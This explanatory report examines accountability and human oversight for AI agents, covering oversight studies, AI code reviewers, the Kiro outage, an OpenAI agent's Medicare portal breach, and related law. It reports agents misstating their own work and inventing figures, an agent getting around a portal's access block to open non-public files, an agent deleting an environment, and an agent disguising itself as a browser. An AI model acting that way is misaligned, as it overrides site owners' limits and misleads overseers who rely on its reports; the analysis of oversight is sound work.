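| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the cart contained two |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | In most cases, the agent didn't scroll to the appetiser section |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's price that it couldn't find |

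The totals exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. In the failed pizza order, the participant read the agent's log and believed it, although the browser showed the real contents of the cart. In the aquarium task, the agent made up an estimate for the child's ticket six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

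Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the results don't show how often oversight fails in ordinary work. No one did the tasks without the agent for comparison. The study does show that oversight can fail even when people familiar with the technology have a detailed record and the power to intervene.

A better display might help, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several. When twelve people judged finished tasks, they recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

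The researchers then built the requirements and assumptions into a new display and tested it against the old one with twelve new participants. Half of the answers they saw were wrong. Participants judged 77 per cent of the answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a group of this size. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

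One likely reason is that the new display relied on the agent's own record of what it had done. If the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark next to that requirement. Reviewers therefore saw the agent's own version of the work they were supposed to check. This resembles what happened at Bybit, although here nobody intended to deceive.

A summary that the invoice agent drafts to support a higher cap could easily have the same fault, so the auditor should sample past payments from the bank's records, not the agent's.

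### Whether AI reviewers can fill the quorum

AI models don't get bored, so a firm might want to use them as some of the five approvers. Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, tested how well models judge finished work. Their benchmark has 280 series of 20 coding requests each, taken from the histories of open-source projects. An agent handles the requests in order, building on its own earlier code, and hidden tests check whether each result is correct.

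The review experiment used 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models. Each was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, for a total of 2,180 items. All ten models then judged every item without being told which model had written it.

Seven of them (four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3) were lenient and accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones. Across all the models, 53 per cent of the verdicts were right, when guessing would give 50. Individual models told the correct version from the wrong one in only 4 to 19 per cent of the pairs.

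A quorum of such reviewers can be worse than a single reviewer. If each reviewer is more likely than not to accept wrong code, a majority is even more likely to accept it. The table applies the earlier formula for a 3-of-5 rule to these results, assuming the five reviewers err independently.

| Reviewers | Code under review | One reviewer accepts it | Three of five accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Wrong | 77–95% | 92–99.9% |
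| Strict | Correct | 42–59% | 35–67% |

A quorum reduced the risk in the earlier calculation because each approver had only a 5 per cent chance of failing, but the same rule increases the risk with lenient AI reviewers. Requiring all five to approve the code would reduce the share of wrong code that passes to between 27 and 77 per cent, but only if their errors are independent.

Models' mistakes probably aren't independent, even between models from different companies. When the ten models worked through the 280 series themselves, all ten failed on 16 per cent of them at the first attempt, and all ten succeeded on another 16 per cent. Cuadron and Gupta calculate that fewer than one series would have fallen into either group if the models' failures had been independent. The models were writing code rather than reviewing it, but the result suggests that the same things are hard for different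 models.

The review test was difficult. The agents had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, often after running their own tests, so the obvious mistakes were presumably gone. No people judged the same items, so the results don't show that human reviewers would do better. A proposal to change a cap is also much shorter than a piece of software, so a model might reliably detect that the supplier list has changed along with the cap. An ordinary program that compares the two policies would certainly detect it.

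Two agents also provide weaker assurance than two people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If both run on the same model, a hostile invoice that deceives one will probably deceive the other, and an attacker with access to that model can test wordings beforehand. One administrator may be able to rewrite both agents' instructions. Two managers can also miss the same thing, as at Bybit, but they may know things that aren't in the request, such as that the head of accounts is on holiday and can't have submitted it. Managers can also lose their jobs over a careless approval, whereas an agent faces no consequences, so adding an agent as an approver doesn't make anyone else accountable for the result.

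A firm could still let a model raise objections without counting its approval towards the three signatures. A lenient model would then do little harm, as long as the human approvers didn't take a lack of objections as reassurance. A strict model might object to half of all good proposals, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

### Remedies for weak review

The simplest response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often, and only about important decisions. For the invoice agent, this means letting the payment system handle small payments within the cap and asking the five approvers only about changes to the limits. The GitHub records partly support this, since approval rose as people did more reviews, but Yu and colleagues didn't test the effect of reducing the number of reviews. Larger decisions are also harder to check, and the Bybit signers failed on a single request of enormous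 value.

Policies approved in advance also reduce the number of decisions. The approvers agree once on the permitted suppliers, amounts and times, and software rejects everything else. Rivas and colleagues suggest this internal check for Bybit, and it works even if a signer is tired or sees a false screen. The evidence for the check is still an argument about one theft. The policy also becomes a more valuable target than any single payment.

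Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's requests. They also suggest a second check on anyone with a long unbroken run of approvals, and showing reviewers their approval rates over time alongside later defects. They tested none of these measures. Rotation would help if repetition dulls attention, but if experienced reviewers approve more because they have learned what the agent does well, rotation would lose that knowledge. The participants in the aquarium study were all new to the agent and most still ended with a wrong answer, which is another reason for caution about rotation. Rotation may also be difficult for a small firm, which may have only five suitable approvers.

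A firm can test whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally sending them a proposal with a deliberate fault. For example, the explanation might mention a cap of 10,000 euros while the policy says 100,000. If three people sign, the firm learns that they didn't catch the mismatch, which approval rates alone can't show. The payment system must refuse the test proposal even if everyone approves it, for example because it contains a nonce that the system has already marked as used.

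The remaining option is to make approval depend on evidence, especially when someone wants to override a failed check. Suppose the payment system blocks a new bank account for a supplier because it doesn't match earlier invoices. An evidence-gated override lets a manager approve the account only if she attaches a specific kind of proof, such as a record that a colleague called the supplier on a number the firm already had. She can't just click "approve anyway" by reflex, and an auditor can later check the call.

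Cuadron and Gupta provide the closest experimental support. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. On average, the share of series of requests that agents completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent. A repaired mistake no longer made the next request more likely to fail. For two of the models, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that verification had failed. The message was more reliable than another model's opinion because it came from tests that the agent could neither see nor change.

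False alarms did little harm as long as they were rare. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit. The study tested agents repairing code, and people, such as managers approving bank accounts, may tire of false alarms sooner.

An evidence-gated override also depends on where the evidence comes from. The system should supply the supplier's phone number from its existing record, so that nobody copies it from a forged invoice, and should refuse the override if that record changed in the past few days.

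## Who answers for what an agent did: the Kiro outage, the Medicare portal and the law

An approval rule protects a system only if the system enforces it. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reportedly let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem without a colleague's approval, and a service went down. Six months later, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the agency running the site didn't notice. Neither company denies that the software was its own, and the arguments have been about who made the mistake, who should have spoken up sooner, and whether anyone broke the law.

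### The Kiro outage

Most public information about the incident comes from a Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, that report relies on four unnamed people, and AWS never published its internal report on the incident. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the Financial Times's claim that Kiro deleted and re-created the environment it was working in. Amazon responded to the Financial Times report with a statement the next day.

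| Point | The newspaper's account | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted and re-created an environment | Misconfigured access controls, which could have caused the same problem with any tool |
| Extent | An interruption of 13 hours | A "brief" interruption of one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
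| Second approval | The engineers didn't need one, although they normally would | No direct answer |
| Another incident | AI tools were involved in a second disruption | No second event affected AWS |

The two versions are compatible on permissions. If Kiro worked with the engineer's access, and that access was wider than anyone had intended, Kiro could delete things that neither of them should have been able to delete. This would be impersonation, unless AWS marked Kiro's actions in some other way.

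Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The request presumably goes to the engineer running it, so it doesn't replace approval by a second person. Amazon hasn't publicly denied that a second approval was missing. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access (access to the systems that customers use), which suggests that some engineers could previously get it without review. Amazon didn't explain in its statement whether a colleague reviews each change or only the grant of access. If it is only the grant, an agent could still delete an environment without review once its operator has access.

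A second incident remains in dispute. Amazon first told the newspaper that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The statements could both be true if the incident occurred outside AWS, elsewhere at Amazon, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

Amazon attributes the December disruption to both "user error" and a "misconfigured role", which could be two different people's mistakes. An engineer may have let Kiro work unsupervised, while an administrator may have given the engineer's role too many permissions months earlier. Amazon hasn't said which of them it means by the user, or who set the role's permissions.

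If Kiro had had its own account, the log would have shown its name. To protect Cost Explorer, AWS would also have had to give Kiro a narrower role, because with the same broad permissions it could still have deleted the environment. AWS would still have answered to customers, because they buy the service from AWS, whether an engineer, an administrator or an agent breaks it. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption, so apparently no compensation claim tested this.

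### Who could identify the agent on the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and has a web portal that offers Medicare statistics, mainly to researchers. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards, and an agent built on it was looking for figures on public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked its access to some of the information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files.

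OpenAI reported that these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the agent retrieved but gives no source, so whether the agent retrieved any remains unresolved.

In late November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. The table uses Australian dates and follows the reconstruction in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

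| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could connect the access with OpenAI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | OpenAI had the records but hadn't examined them |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | OpenAI, since nobody at the agency saw the email that day |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's security team, if it believed the email |
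| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | The agency and the directorate |
| 19 September | The offices of the prime minister and other ministers learn of the breach, as does the AI Safety Institute | Much of the government |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because the agent opened the files between 4 and 5 am in eastern Australia, when it was still 17 June in San Francisco.

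The agent didn't need an account at Services Australia, so the agency's account records couldn't identify it. The agency had logs, but its staff examined them for this incident only after OpenAI told them what to look for. On 15 September, they confirmed the weakness, which showed that someone could have entered the way OpenAI described. To learn whether the agent had done anything else, they had to compare their logs with OpenAI's description of the incident. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

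OpenAI didn't discover the breach at the time either. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a review it began after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The first 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI knew it had something to report. Giving every test run a separate identity, attached to each request that leaves the company's network, would make such a search easier, but someone would still have to search, or an automatic alert would have to flag the breach. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had let it report a later incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is only one case, and the account is the company's own, but the faster report came from monitoring,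 not from a new kind of credential.

OpenAI knew whose agent it was throughout the next 29 days, so identification did not cause the delay. Kwon explained that the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that its staff treated the matter as technical and wrote to technical counterparts. He called the response "not good enough" and said it would have been better to inform the agency with only partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

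The government then took nine days to pass the news from one inbox to the prime minister's office. The agency had classified the incident as low-impact, and a briefing for the responsible minister said it had no regulatory implications. On 18 September, the agency's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI's delay came first and was longer, but the documents don't show that the agency tried to inform the public quickly.

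In the first official account, in September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal", Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. But according to the later reconstruction, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal.

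None of the credentials described so far would have stopped this agent. A public website serves visitors who don't identify themselves, and an agent that ignores a refusal can also leave out its name. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much governance the parties share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared platform. In the third, agents meet strangers on the open internet, where no central authority governs them and many of the necessary controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. The report covers dealings between agents, but the Medicare case had the same structure as the third setting. Services Australia controlled the portal, while only OpenAI controlled the agent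 and the records that could identify it.

### What Australia's inquiries recommended

A parliamentary committee, one of two bodies that examined the case, sent early advice to the prime minister on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia.

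Separately, government agencies carried out a "rapid review". On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but published neither the full report nor its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, this creates no reporting duty and sets no start date. The government also announced a regulator with power to penalise companies that don't report incidents quickly, but it doesn't plan to introduce the legislation until 2027.

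A reporting duty suits a case like this one because, when only the company that runs an agent can tell whose it was, the victim depends on that company to come forward. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies would probably get some protection from penalties if they report in time. That would give them a reason to look for incidents that nobody else would find.

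It is still unclear whether OpenAI committed a crime. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intend the access and know it is unauthorised. An agent isn't a person, and OpenAI maintains that nobody there intended the breach. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked him about it. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

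The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that are responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and that didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to find an employee who intended the break-in, but they would still have to prove what the company did and didn't do beforehand. Edison notes that the government hasn't yet defined how much a company must have known or how careless it must have been. Records of who widened an agent's permissions, and on what evidence, could support either side.

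### Contracts that no person reviewed

Contract law dealt with automated buyers long before AI agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract.

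If UETA applied, the firm whose agent ordered forty unwanted chairs in response to a forged email couldn't escape the order merely because no employee had seen it. But Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and the Act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, which a court may infer from their conduct. The firm could still argue, for example, that the supplier must have realised that forty chairs were a mistake.

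The agent has no liability of its own under these rules. The official comments on the Act describe an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses the tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of their users rather than as agents in the legal sense.

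A separate account matters under section 9, which deals with proof. An electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can show this in any manner, including with evidence of how well a security procedure worked. A supplier with a signed mandate, a chain of credentials and a fresh revocation check has strong evidence that the order came from the firm, while a supplier with only an email has less. If the order was the firm's own, the firm would owe the money in either case.

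The limits attached to an account can affect more directly whether the firm is bound, provided the supplier can see them. Under ordinary agency law, a firm may be bound when an employee exceeds her instructions, if the other party reasonably believed she had authority. If courts apply the same reasoning to software, a supplier who accepts a 12,000-euro order under a mandate that states a 5,000-euro cap will struggle to show that its belief was reasonable. If the cap exists only inside the firm's payment system, the firm can't use it to argue that the supplier's belief was unreasonable, because the supplier couldn't have known of it.

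### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online.

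In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal didn't expect a customer to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

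Identification played no part in the case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and Air Canada didn't deny that the chatbot was its own. If the chatbot had had an account with a unique identifier and a complete log, these would have supplied the same evidence more neatly. There is also no reason to think the airline would have won if its employee directory had included an entry for the chatbot.

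The decision is often cited for more than it can support. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, the amount was small, and Air Canada submitted little evidence about how its chatbot worked. The case also concerned wrong information rather than a payment or purchase. Still, a firm that tries to disown what its program told customers will find the tribunal's reasoning hard to escape.

### Whether an agent must identify itself

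Sometimes a customer authorises an agent but the website it visits does not. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in a federal court in California over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop from within a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, so that Amazon couldn't tell the agent from the customer, and that Perplexity had ignored demands to stop. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer with her permission, and so has the same rights as she does. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to keep seeing advertisements.

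In March 2026, the court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The judge thought Amazon would probably be able to show that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. That could make the access unauthorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An appeals court took a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company kept using Facebook members' accounts with their consent after Facebook had told it to stop.

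The appeals court soon paused the injunction. At that point, in March, no court had given a final judgment, so a firm that wants to rely on *Amazon v. Perplexity* should first check what has happened in the appeal. The preliminary ruling concerned a company that had entered password-protected accounts after the website's owner objected, and it didn't create a general duty for agents to announce themselves.

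Here an agent's identity could affect liability itself, as well as the evidence. If an agent identifies itself, the website can authorise its access or refuse it, and after a refusal anyone who sends the agent back knows that it isn't welcome. The website doesn't get this choice when the agent logs in as the customer. The same problem arises when a firm's invoice agent uses a clerk's password to collect bills from a supplier's portal. The clerk's consent may not be enough, and the firm would be safer using an account that the supplier has agreed to.

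Perplexity's objection still has some force. A shop that can recognise agents can block those that compete with its own services or ignore its advertisements. A duty to identify agents would give websites this power unless another rule limited its use. Better credentials can't solve this competition problem.

### Logs, oversight and two people under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act directly regulates records and supervision, but its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers isn't on the high-risk list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent.

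Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law requires something different. Six months is short for a payment dispute, so a firm that wants to use its logs in court would have to keep them longer.

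Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can supervise it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

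Article 14(5) explicitly requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera recording against a database. The user of such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. They must be natural persons, so two AI reviewers, or one employee and one agent, don't satisfy the rule. Article 12 also requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified the result.

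This requirement is weaker in some ways than the 3-of-5 rule for the invoice agent's cap. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, allow one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the requester can also be an approver. They also allow the system to log each verification automatically, without personal signatures. The requirement can be set aside for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, so several of the most consequential uses could go ahead with only one person checking.

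The two people also verify a single match. They don't vote on lowering the threshold at which the software reports a match, although that change would affect everyone who later walks past the camera. Article 14(5) is a legal precedent for having several people confirm an action, but not for having them approve a boundary change.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

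The Act places its duties and fines on the companies that provide and use AI systems. Giving each agent a separate account could make the required logs easier to read, but it wouldn't transfer any of the company's duties to the agent. The Act doesn't decide who compensates a rejected applicant or an unpaid supplier. In such a case, a missing log may help the other side, because it leaves the company with little evidence for its version of events.

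### A named agent or sponsor as a place for blame

Some people object that naming agents can make accountability worse. A firm that has given its agent a name, a job title and a staff directory entry can more easily tell a customer that the agent made the mistake. Air Canada came close to arguing this about a chatbot that had no job title. An apology that calls an agent "rogue" similarly draws attention away from the people who chose the agent's task, safeguards and internet access.

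The legal reply to this part of the objection is strong because none of the rules above lets an agent take over its owner's liability. An agent has no money for damages and can't go to prison, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected the attempt to separate the agent from the company. Naming the agent is dangerous only if the investigation stops at the agent. A shared account would help an evasive firm more than a named agent would, because the firm could then claim not to know which of its programs had acted, or whether an employee had.

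The objection is harder to answer for sponsors. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a complex automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The metaphor comes from the part of a car that protects the passengers in a crash, though in Elish's cases the human protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An Entra sponsor could be in this position. The head of accounts must answer for the invoice agent's purpose, but she can't inspect its credentials and may never have voted on its cap. Amazon's phrase "user error" could likewise shift blame onto the engineer who ran Kiro, if somebody else had configured the role.

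The law only partly protects her. Courts generally hold the employer liable to outsiders for mistakes employees make in their work, so the supplier would sue the firm. But the firm can dismiss her or cut her bonus, and a clear record with her name on it makes that easier.

A fair reply is that the firm should record more names, each with a specific decision. Suppose three approvers raised the cap to 50,000 euros in December. In January the head of accounts, who is the agent's sponsor, reported several mismatched invoices and asked for a lower cap. In February the agent paid 38,000 euros to a fraudster. If the firm's records name only the sponsor, she looks responsible. If they also show who raised the cap and that she asked to lower it, an investigator can see that she gave a warning, and can ask why the approvers ignored it and why she didn't switch the agent off when she had the right to.

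However, more names can spread blame so thinly that nobody is held responsible. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how a firm's agents fail together, lists "responsibility diffusion" as one of thirteen risks. In its running example, several customer-service agents each give the same customer a credit within their own limit, but together the credits exceed the firm's cap on compensation. A good log can contribute to the problem, because every agent has its own name and an auditor who checks them one by one finds that none did anything wrong. The fault lies in the missing check on the total, which may not have been any one team's job.

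The same thing can happen among the three approvers. Their personal signatures prevent them from denying their votes, but the firm has to decide in advance how much each should answer for. It could make the finance director answer for any loss above the old 5,000-euro cap, whoever else signed, and give her a veto over raising the cap. She would then have a reason to read the next proposal carefully.
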